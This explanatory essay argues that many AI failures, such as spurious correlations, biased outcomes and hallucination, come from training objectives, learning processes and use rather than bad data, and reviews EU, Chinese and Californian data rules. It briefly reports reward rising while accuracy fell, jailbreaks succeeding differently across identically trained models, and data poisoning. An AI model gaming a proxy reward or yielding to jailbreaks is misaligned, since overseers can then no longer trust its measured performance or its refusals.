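# Which AI failure modes are not caused by bad training data

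## How models are trained and what clean data would mean

Most of what is now called artificial intelligence is machine learning, meaning software that gets its behaviour from examples, whereas older programs follow rules that people wrote by hand. A machine-learning model is essentially a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer runs an example through the formula, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next example. Together, the examples are called the training data.

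Models built this way can fail in ways their makers did not intend. For example, a chatbot may invent a court case, or a hiring tool may mark women down. People tend to suspect the training data first. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call it "a common refrain" that such systems misbehave when their "data is biased", and reply that "not all problems should be blamed on the data". Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, describes the idea that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset as a "surprisingly sticky belief" that survives clear evidence to the contrary. The general form of this belief is the data-centric framing, the view that AI failures come mainly from flawed data and that better data is the main way to prevent them. This view appeals to lawmakers because inspectors can read stored data.

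Bad training data may explain some AI failures but not others. Telling which requires some knowledge of what else goes into a model, and a definition of good data precise enough to dispute.

### From raw text to a working assistant

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict a large body of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, the error at that position is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. Training lowers the average error, which does not measure whether the text is true.

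The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which is rare. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web text and a large collection of scientific PDFs. Next comes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then a stage of 50 or 100 billion more that include many long documents. Throughout, people decided which duplicates to delete and which good sources to repeat.

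A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not yet act as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large model fresh from pretraining, named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the position of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had also gone through the later training stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

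Supervised fine-tuning is the first step in that conversion. Developers collect example prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers, still one token at a time. In the classic method, people write the answers. Olmo 3's training set also includes synthetic answers with long passages of worked reasoning.

This method is hard to apply to qualities such as politeness, because there is no single correct polite reply to write down. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists safety, tone and creativity among the qualities that are hard to specify this way. Preference training uses comparisons instead, moving a model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several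 answers to a prompt and people say which they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r, called the reward. They usually fit it so that the chance of answer A beating answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give even odds, and a much higher score for one answer makes it almost certain to win. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to increase r − βD, where D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point and β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a model trained too hard on a proxy stops improving at what the proxy is meant to measure.

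Where a program can check the answer, developers can train a model without raters. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the language model Mellum 2 was trained this way because every prompt in the set allowed "an unambiguous, programmatic correctness check" and the developers wanted to keep a reward model's noise out of the training signal. In a common version of the method, the model attempts each task several times, the checker scores the attempts, and training makes those that beat the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from that task. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few processors, concludes that this kind of training sharpens abilities a model already has and does not expand them. In its summary of the later stages, fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning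 teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program teaches judgment.

The order of training stages is partly simplified for teaching. Olmo 3's midtraining data already includes instructions and reasoning that nominally belong to a later stage. Companies also repeat the process, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as ongoing, with developers continually updating the ratings, test prompts, safety policies and reward models.

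Once a model is in use, its parameters usually stay fixed, but its behaviour still depends on the deploying company's instructions, what the user types, the documents and tools it can access, and chance in the choice of each token. How people use the output also matters. Suresh and Guttag give the example of criminal-justice tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some courts have used them for a different purpose, to help decide how long a sentence should be.

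### What shapes a model besides its data

The objective or reward used in each training stage also shapes the model, separately from the examples. Two training runs with the same prompts produce different models if one rewards short answers and the other rewards long ones. A reward can also rise while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

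The learning process, which is less visible, includes the design of the model, the rule for updating its parameters, and a good deal of chance, since training begins from random parameters and takes the examples in shuffled order. A number called the random seed determines both. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifty copies of an image classifier on the same photographs with the same code, changing only the seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In a medical case, two models for detecting diabetic eye disease behaved almost identically on the four types of camera in their training data but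 quite differently on a fifth.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data equally well and the data does not determine which one training produces. If the photographs alone caused the errors, all fifty copies should have had the same weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models when they studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that the choice of pretraining data strongly affects how often jailbreaks succeed, but which ones succeed depends far more on the particular pretraining run.

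Engineering choices can have more predictable effects. Suresh and Guttag note that when engineers shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, the smaller model tends to keep the frequent patterns in the data and lose the rare ones. People who fit the rare patterns then get worse results, even though the dataset is the same.

### Two senses of "training data"

People can argue for a long time about whether data caused a failure if they mean different things by "data". In the narrow sense, training data is the texts, images and worked examples that a model learns to predict or imitate. In the wide sense, it also includes human ratings, training tasks and the model's own graded outputs. Statutes define the term in their own ways.

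The post-training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) shows how much a published dataset can differ from the data a model is trained on. Its preference stage takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of answer pairs labeled to show which answer is preferred. The model writes its own answers to those prompts, a ready-made reward model scores them, and a separate rule lowers the scores of answers that are too long. An audit of the answers and labels in HH-RLHF would therefore examine material that this stage never used. The scored answers it did use were generated during training, so they could not have been inspected beforehand.

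The boundary between the senses is not always clear. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses one formulation for both fixed datasets and text that the model generates during training, and allows them to be combined in any order. Even the wide sense includes the ratings but not the formula that turns them into a reward, the penalty for drifting or the program that checks an answer. If the term covered those as well, it would mean "everything that happened in training", and blaming the data would be uninformative.

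### Bad data and missing data

Clean data is data in which every item is true, lawful, harmless and correctly labelled. No web-scale collection comes near this standard, and it is useful mainly as a thought experiment.

Data can fail to be clean in several ways. An item can be false, like a page with the wrong date for a battle. It can be true but harmful, like working instructions for a nerve agent. It can have the wrong label. In Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of more than three million wildlife photographs, one species label sometimes covers up to ten frames even though the animal appears in only a few. An item can also be poisoned, meaning that an attacker planted it to change what the model does, which makes it harmful even if it reads as innocent.

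People use "biased" for at least three different conditions, which Suresh and Guttag help to separate. Sometimes the labels are faulty. A tool meant to predict crime learns from arrests, and since police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, an arrest record is a skewed measure of who offended. Clean labels would remove that bias. Sometimes the sample is unbalanced. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States, against 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it does markedly worse on some kinds of picture from countries such as Pakistan and India, though no individual picture is at fault. And sometimes the data is an accurate record of an unfair world. Text from a given decade links "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, and a model picks up the link from sentences that may each be true and inoffensive. Cleaning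 works item by item, so it can leave such a pattern in place. It can also miss data that passes inspection but still carries over a behavioural trait from the model that wrote it.

The ImageNet case is a coverage gap, meaning that a kind of case is missing from the data although every item present is correct. A gap can also be partial. If pregnant women make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, a model has less to learn from about them, even when the sampling was perfect. Gaps become visible under distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a review of failures in recent models, explains that two versions of a model can both do well on the training data and still behave differently on other kinds of data. For example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because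 the coin was always there in training.

Missing data and bad data need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag give a hypothetical example of two colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses too many in women, and improves it by adding more records of women. The other trains a model on human ratings of job applicants, finds that it rates women lower, and adds more data on women, but sees no change. Adding data helped the first model because the medical records were sound but included too few women. It didn't help the second because the human ratings were prejudiced against women, and the added ratings had the same prejudice.

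### The clean-data test

The clean-data test is whether a failure would still occur if the data were clean and everything else in training and use stayed the same. It has three possible results.

- The failure comes from bad items. Clean the data and it goes away, or becomes much rarer.
- The failure comes from a coverage gap. It survives the cleaning, but correct examples of some missing kind of case would have prevented it.
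- The failure comes from the objective, the learning process or use. It survives the cleaning because of what training rewarded, how the model learned from its examples, or the conditions in which people ran it.

More than one verdict can apply to the same failure, and often does.

To keep all else the same, cleaning has to replace each bad item with a good one of the same kind. Deletion alone can leave a gap in the data, as when removing every mislabelled bobcat leaves no bobcats. Some harmful text has no good version, so whoever removes it is choosing to leave a gap.

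Whether bad training data caused a failure can also depend on what counts as training data. Suppose raters favour long answers whatever their quality, and the model becomes long-winded. If training data means only the texts the model imitates, bad data did not cause the failure, because those texts could all have been flawless. In a wider sense, the ratings are data too. They scored long answers too highly, and better ratings would have prevented the failure. Both senses are valid, but a rule that covers only the texts would miss the cause.

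A literal test on a large model would mean training it a second time on cleaned data, which hardly anyone can do. Olmo 3's largest version took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its main reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a cost its makers put at roughly $2.75 million. So the evidence usually comes from small models, artificial tasks in which the researchers know every example is correct because they made it, or mathematical argument. Such results may not carry over fully to the big commercial systems, and how well they do varies from failure to failure.

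### A cow on a beach

A familiar example illustrates two of the verdicts. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in a pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turned the idea into a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs where most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels in deserts. The network can do well by sorting green landscapes from beige ones.

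If every photograph has the right label, there is nothing to clean, which rules out the first verdict. But there is a coverage gap, because pictures of cows on beaches, in barns and on roads would have helped.

The learning process may share the blame, however. Suppose grass appears in 80% of the cow pictures. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) points out that such a dataset already contains enough information to show that grass is not what makes a cow, since a fifth of the cows appear without it. Ordinary training doesn't use that information, because it minimizes average error and relying on a cue that works four times in five reduces that error. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes a different objective for photographs that come from several environments, such as one with grass behind 80% of the cows and another with 90%. It adds a penalty when the best way to predict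 the label from the model's internal features differs between environments. Relying on grass incurs this penalty because grass predicts cows to a different degree in each environment, while the animal's shape predicts them equally well in both. A different objective might therefore have produced a model that recognizes the cow itself, using the same photographs.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text, notes that it works only if the misleading cue varies across the training environments while the real relationship stays the same. If every cow in every picture stands on grass, no penalty can separate cows from grass, and the failure comes entirely from the lack of other pictures. Bad labels would also hurt. Under the strictest version of the method, a few pictures tagged "cow" with no cow in them could lead the model to discard the features of actual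 cows.

The cow example is only an illustration, and nobody outside the company could check the commercial tagger's training data. Beery and colleagues' paper provides stronger evidence. It uses pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes, at twenty sites in the American Southwest. Experts labeled the pictures by species. A classifier trained on pictures from ten of the sites misclassified 19.06% of animal pictures taken at those same sites on other days, and 41.04% of those from nine sites it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than twice as high. The mix of species was similar in both groups of sites, so it probably does not explain the difference.

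More data of the same kind improved accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training sites to ten made no clear difference either, although Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with far more sites. Researchers still use the collection to test recognition in unfamiliar places, as in *WildIng* (2026).

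### "Some dataset would have fixed it"

One could object that if photographs of beaches would have prevented the cow classifier's failure, that failure was a data problem after all. By the same reasoning, every other failure would be a data problem too, because for each one some dataset exists that would have prevented it.

One version of this is a real claim about how models behave, and jbetker (2023) makes it strongly in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*. After training many generative models at OpenAI, jbetker noticed that, given enough parameters and time, nearly all models trained on the same dataset ended up behaving the same way. Their design and settings made little difference. jbetker concludes that behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else".

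jbetker's claim is partly right. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models trained with different seeds, and found that the larger models became more alike again late in training, while the smallest never did. But the models converged sooner and more reliably on common words than on rare ones, and many failures happen in rare cases. The fifty nominally identical image classifiers also diverged on pixelated pictures. Besides, the models jbetker compared were all trained to approximate a dataset, and when the objective is fixed, the data will naturally seem to be all that matters. Even if the claim were entirely true, it would not follow that bad items cause the failures, because a model that converged perfectly on cows in pastures could still miss a cow on a beach.

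The other version of the claim is purely logical and cannot be false. For any failure, one can imagine a dataset that contains that situation many times with the right response, and say that training on it would have prevented the failure. Because the imagined dataset can include whatever it needs to, no observation could count against the claim. The same reasoning could blame every failure on any other ingredient, such as the reward or the lack of a human guard, because one can always imagine a reward that would have penalised the failure or a guard who would have caught it in time.

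A claim about missing data is useful when it names the missing cases before the model fails. For example, someone can check and act on the claim that a classifier's training data includes no cows away from grass and that farmers on the coast will use it. Making such a claim requires knowing where the model will be used, which the dataset doesn't show, and for a general-purpose assistant the list of situations is open-ended. Hooker adds that changing a model's design can be less of a burden than collecting comprehensive data.

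An inspector can examine only the data that exists. If the data consists of ten thousand sharp, lawful, correctly labelled photographs of cows on grass, checking whether each one is sound gives the inspector no reason to reject any of them.

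## What governance documents say about training data

Governments have still built rules around inspecting data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave one of the plainest statements of the reasoning in its White Paper on AI, a non-binding document published in February 2020 to invite comments on a future law. The Commission wrote that "without data, there is no AI", and that what many systems do will "very much depend on the data set" behind them. It listed training data first among six subjects for regulation, ahead of accuracy and human oversight. It wanted data sets to be broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough in gender and ethnicity to prevent discrimination, and companies to protect privacy. If a system failed a check because of its data, the company might have to retrain it in the EU.

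In *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, the Scottish Government's reply to the consultation, ministers agreed that training data is "fundamental" to how machine-learning applications perform. In the White Paper itself, the Commission also traced some risks to flaws in a system's overall design and noted that people choose the goals a system optimises.

### From the White Paper to law

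The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turned the idea into legal duties. Article 10 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, the companies that develop them and put them on the market. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. A general-purpose language model therefore comes under Article 10 only when someone builds it into a system for a high-risk use.

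*Article 10* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, requires data sets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Providers must examine them for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and then act on what they find. They must also identify "data gaps or shortcomings". Recital 67, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, explains that good data helps ensure that a system "performs as intended and safely" and does not become a source of discrimination (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

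Article 10 covers gaps in the data as well as errors. It defines completeness relative to the system's intended purpose, so an inspector can work out which cases might be missing. For a tool that reads children's chest X-rays, for example, an inspector can check how many children are in the data. This works less well for an assistant that people may use for anything.

No provider has to comply yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of detailed technical standards for compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies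 had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management.

Other rules on training data already apply. Under a separate part of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The summary must list the main sources, including the web domains that supplied the most material. It is mainly meant to help copyright holders, who cannot enforce their rights without knowing whether a company used their work. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The template covers what the data contains but sets no standard for its quality.

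California's AB 2013 also requires only disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI that Californians can use have had to post a high-level description of their datasets. The description covers where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it and whether any of it is synthetic. The law counts fine-tuning as training. Its operative text doesn't mention any particular harm.

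China's rules come closest to demanding clean data. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, bind companies that offer them to the public in mainland China. These companies must take training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and work to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds in a technical document, TC260-003. If more than 5% of a source's material is illegal or harmful, the company should not collect from it. People must then check at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole collection, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A separate automated check, using keywords and classifiers, must cover at least 10% of the data, with a required pass rate of 98%. The listed harms range from political subversion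 to discrimination and infringement of others' rights. A national standard on the same subject took effect on 1 November 2025.

A data collection can pass this kind of spot check and still be flawed. At the manual check's pass rate of 96%, a collection of a billion documents could contain 40 million bad ones. A collection could also pass while missing a whole kind of case, because checkers can sample only the items it contains. The call for diversity addresses this second problem in principle, but neither pass rate measures diversity.

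### Whether ratings and rewards count

The scope of a data rule depends on how the law defines training data. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, defines it as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters".

On a plain reading, this covers human ratings as well as the texts a model imitates. Developers use ratings to fit parameters in preference training, and recital 67 applies the quality standards to data sets "including the labels", of which ratings are one kind. Some methods train the language model directly on raters' comparisons. Others use the ratings to fit a reward model. A company might object that it never sells the reward model, but it builds that model only to shape the product it does sell.

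It is less clear whether rewards count as training data. When a program scores a model's answer during training, the score helps to fit the parameters, so it seems to meet the definition. Yet the duties in Article 10 assume that the provider has a data set to examine. The answers and their scores are generated only during training, and a company may not keep them. The formula or program that produces the score is software, and calling it data would stretch the word a long way. Article 10 does not apply yet, so no court has had to settle these questions under it.

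The definition therefore covers more than the narrow sense of training data and may cover most of the wide sense. But the quality criteria are poorly suited to ratings. Suppose a rater prefers the more neatly formatted of two answers, although the other is more useful. The record of that choice contains no error, because it accurately reports the rater's preference. To call the choice a mistake, an inspector would have to decide what the rater should have preferred, and the criterion "free of errors" does not help with that decision.

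### The argument in four steps

Behind much of the regulation is an argument that the documents seldom set out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Models learn their behaviour from data.
2. So bad behaviour reflects bad data.
3. So correcting the data corrects the behaviour.
4. So data is what to regulate.

Yalta and Yalta (2026) write in *Smart Data Portfolios* that many failures blamed on algorithms "originate in the composition and governance of training data". As evidence, they cite research on models that learned from discriminatory records, people re-identified from supposedly anonymous data, and image classifiers that did worse on pictures slightly different from their training images.

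The first premise is true, but so is the claim that there is no AI without an objective, because a dataset changes no parameter until training measures the model's output against a goal. Step 2 depends on the much stronger claim that data is the only ingredient that can go wrong. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty image classifiers on identical photographs, and the classifiers still differed widely in how well they handled pixelated pictures, which is a counterexample to that claim.

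Step 2 also fails when no individual item is bad, as with a classifier trained on images that show cows only on grass. Defenders of step 2 can reply that a dataset with gaps is bad data, and Article 10 also treats gaps as a defect. This is a reasonable use of the words, but it changes the remedy from checking items to finding the missing cases.

Step 3 can fail even when bad data did cause the behaviour. Correcting a file doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the company has to retrain the model or train it further. The corrected dataset may still contain few examples of some group, and a training method that minimises average error will then give that group little weight. There may also be no agreed meaning of "correct". An inspector can look up the date of a battle, but not how a bank should divide its mistakes between two groups of customers.

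### Bias as a test case

The data-centric framing is popular largely because of bias, where data often is at fault. The White Paper cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Standard collections of face pictures at the time consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data is a likely explanation. This is an inference, because Buolamwini and Gebru tested the finished products and the vendors had not published their training data.

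Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that the AI Act requires providers to look for bias but does not define it. Researchers mostly discuss bias as a property of data, and the classifications Meding reviews list between two and 21 kinds. Meding adds that data is only one source of unfair results, which also come from design decisions and unequal power. Developers can address bias before training by altering the data, during training by making fairness part of the objective, or after training by adjusting the output, but the bias duties in Article 10 concern the data.

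In a 2021 article largely about design decisions, Hooker argues that two models can learn from the same data and reach almost the same overall accuracy, yet fail different people. One cause is compression. Engineers can delete most of a network's parameters with little effect on its average score, so it is easy to miss the harm to people with rare patterns, which Suresh and Guttag also described. The length of training matters too. A network tends to learn common features early and unusual ones late, so stopping early does the most harm to people with unusual features. A third cause is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model and adds random noise. This makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a given person was in the data, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn from the few records of a small group. A company that makes a model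 cheaper or more private can therefore shift its errors onto a minority without changing the dataset.

Changing the training objective can have a large effect even when the data stay the same. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. A network trained in the usual way, to minimise average error, got 95.8% of test pictures right overall but only 37.8% in the group where it did worst. When the researchers used the same photographs but minimised the error of whichever group was doing worst at the time, accuracy for the worst group rose to 86.7% and overall accuracy fell to 93.5%.

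The experiment does not rule out the dataset as a cause. The second method needed extra data on which group each person belonged to, and adding more pictures of blond men might also have worked. But both networks were trained on the same photographs, and one failed most of the time on one group while the other mostly succeeded. A regulator who looked only at the photographs would have missed that difference.

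Even if the data is complete and accurate, the developer still has to choose what "fair" means because, as Meding notes, some measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible. For example, a bank might turn away loan applicants whom a tool flags as unlikely to repay. Of every 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 200 in group B would not repay. The tool is equally accurate for both groups on two measures, since it catches 80% of the non-payers in each and 80% of its flags in each are correct. In group A, it makes 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so it wrongly flags 20% of the 500 people who would have repaid. In group B, it makes 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 800 people who would have repaid. A reliable applicant is therefore four times as likely to be turned away by mistake in group A as in group B.

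Better records would not remove the difference. If p is the share of a group who would not repay, c the share of those whom the tool catches and v the share of its flags that are right, then the share of reliable applicants it wrongly flags is

c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If c and v are equal for both groups but p is not, the rate of wrong flags must differ between the groups, unless the tool catches nobody or never flags anyone wrongly. The bank can equalise the rate of wrong flags instead, but then c or v will differ. Someone has to decide which inequality is more acceptable, and they can't get that answer from the dataset.

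For some groups, good enough data may not exist. *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues this about disabled people. Disability depends partly on a person's surroundings, and it covers so many different conditions that each subgroup is small. An AI system may treat disabled people as outliers even when the data includes them. Their records are also unusually easy to trace back to them, and many have good reasons not to disclose a disability. Article 4a, added to the EU's AI Act in 2026, lets providers and users of a wider range of AI systems process sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must limit access to the data and delete it afterwards, among other conditions. *The Limits of Representation* argues that people would give up privacy for a remedy that may not work. This argument is strongest for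 small and varied groups, and much weaker for women, who are half the population and easy to count.

### Debiasing as policy

The fullest criticism of the framing as policy is *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report by Balayn and Gürses of Delft University of Technology. The campaign group European Digital Rights commissioned it. Balayn and Gürses reviewed EU policy documents on AI and discrimination and found that they favoured "debiasing" datasets, which means adjusting them statistically so that a model treats groups more equally. They found that the documents wrongly suggested that a system built on a debiased dataset would not discriminate, which is the strongest form of step 3 of the argument above. They also found that the documents neglected biases that arise in models and their outputs.

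Balayn and Gürses object to relying on debiasing partly for technical reasons. The methods work only up to a point, even for a single definition of fairness, and researchers have tested them in few areas of life, often with American ideas of discrimination in mind. Their larger objection is political. If lawmakers ask a company to remove bias from its data, the company ends up deciding what counts as discrimination and when it has done enough, and nobody asks whether the system should exist. A tool that claims to read criminal tendencies from faces would be no more acceptable if it were equally wrong about everyone. Balayn and Gürses still see a place for debiasing, but they want policymakers to recommend it only for the narrow uses it suits, and to give affected people and independent auditors more power.

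Lawmakers have since addressed part of this criticism. The AI Act now bans nine practices regardless of data quality, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work and in schools. The newest ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. For systems not built for that purpose, the ban depends on whether their "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable, and whether the provider has adequate safeguards. Suggested safeguards include cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The amending regulation also names unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and attacks by outsiders as risks that the Act's high-risk rules address. Calling the whole Act data-centric would therefore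 be unfair. That framing is most visible in Article 10 and its recital, and in how people talk about bias.

### The case for regulating data

Step 4 can hold without steps 2 and 3. A regulator may accept that many failures have causes other than bad training data and still start with data, because data affects how well models work and outsiders can check it.

It is well established that training data affects a model's performance. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) cites research in which better selection, coverage and labelling of data often improved a model more than a more complex design did. Rules about data can also prevent harm. An auditor can check whether a set of heart-attack records includes enough women before a hospital uses a model trained on it, whereas a test of the finished model would reveal poor performance on women only if someone thought to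 test it on them.

Yalta and Yalta add that people who have lost out from an automated decision want to know which data the company used and who allowed it, and rarely ask how the model works. Yalta and Yalta propose that regulators treat training data somewhat as they treat a bank's investments. A regulator would decide which categories of data a company may use, set upper and lower limits on the share of each, and cap the total risk. Within those limits, the company would choose the mixture that performs best. The rules would not cover the model's design, so they would not go out of date when designs change.

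That independence from design is also the proposal's weakness. Yalta and Yalta's own survey of fairness research lists badly specified objectives as a source of harm, along with coverage gaps, skewed labels and feedback effects. A cap on categories of data would not fix a badly specified objective. Outsiders can also inspect more than the data. The code that computes a reward is a file too, usually far shorter than the dataset, and a company can keep records of its training settings. The White Paper suggested that developers document what a model is meant to optimise.

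Wang and Groth have some evidence on how easily companies can audit their data. With two colleagues, they interviewed fourteen people in the EU between April and December 2025 about meeting the data-quality requirements of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Some interviewees built models or managed data at banks, a retailer, and transport and health organisations, and four did legal and compliance work in auditing. Each interview lasted about an hour. To get frank answers, the researchers also described invented situations, such as a dataset of unclear origin or an approaching audit, and asked what the interviewee's team would actually do.

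The interviewees described a persistent gap between the law's principles and their work. Engineers wanted to know which checks and records would count as enough evidence. It was often unclear whether the technical or the legal team was responsible for a problem. Data passed through many separate tools, and no one could easily follow it from end to end. Teams tended to deal with data quality when an audit was coming rather than routinely. Wang and Groth connect this to the software, which is good at catching broken formats and sudden changes in the numbers but rarely records why a company was allowed to collect data. If a person asks a company to delete their data, copies may survive in old training sets.

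The researchers interviewed fourteen people they found through contacts and professional events. Such a sample cannot represent all of European industry, and the interviews took place before Article 10 applied to anyone. Some of the participants' uncertainty may come from missing standards, and that part should ease once the standards appear. But most of them worked on fairly conventional systems, such as those that forecast sales, detect fraud or predict disease, where the training data is a set of stored records about identifiable people or things. Article 10 suits these systems best. Keeping equivalent records for a language model would mean documenting trillions of tokens, its raters' judgments, and answers that the model wrote and a program scored during training.

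## Hallucination in models trained on error-free text

Even if a company documented all of those tokens and removed every false statement, a model trained on the remaining text would still hallucinate, meaning it would sometimes give a plausible false statement as fact. The main evidence is a mathematical proof that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech first set out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

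"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a birthday as its running example. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. This can happen even if nobody has published a wrong date, because the model has learned that a date follows "was born on" and supplies one whether or not the correct date was in its training data.

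Some models never make such errors, which makes it harder to prove that errors must occur. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" states nothing false, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. But both are bad at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text outside the training set. The proof shows that a model that does this task well will produce errors.

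### From writing to judging

Writing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones can't produce only the true ones.

Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible texts a model might produce into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The training text comes only from V. They then construct a quiz in which each item is a text to be classified as valid or as an error. Half the items are valid texts, drawn with the same frequencies as in the source of the training text. The other half are errors, all equally likely. The model can take this quiz without further training. Its answer counts as "valid" if it would produce the text with probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "error" otherwise.

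The theorem connects the quiz to what the model writes:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Take all the texts above the threshold of 1/|E|. The model gives them some total probability, and they have some total probability in the source of the training text. δ is the difference between the two totals.

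The proof handles the two kinds of quiz mistake separately, starting with accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model accepts it only if it would write that error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the quiz. So accepted errors contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other mistake is to reject a valid text. Valid texts make up only half the quiz, so if rejected ones make up 10% of the quiz, they make up 20% of the source text. The model must then also assign 20% of its probability, give or take δ, to texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for little of that, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

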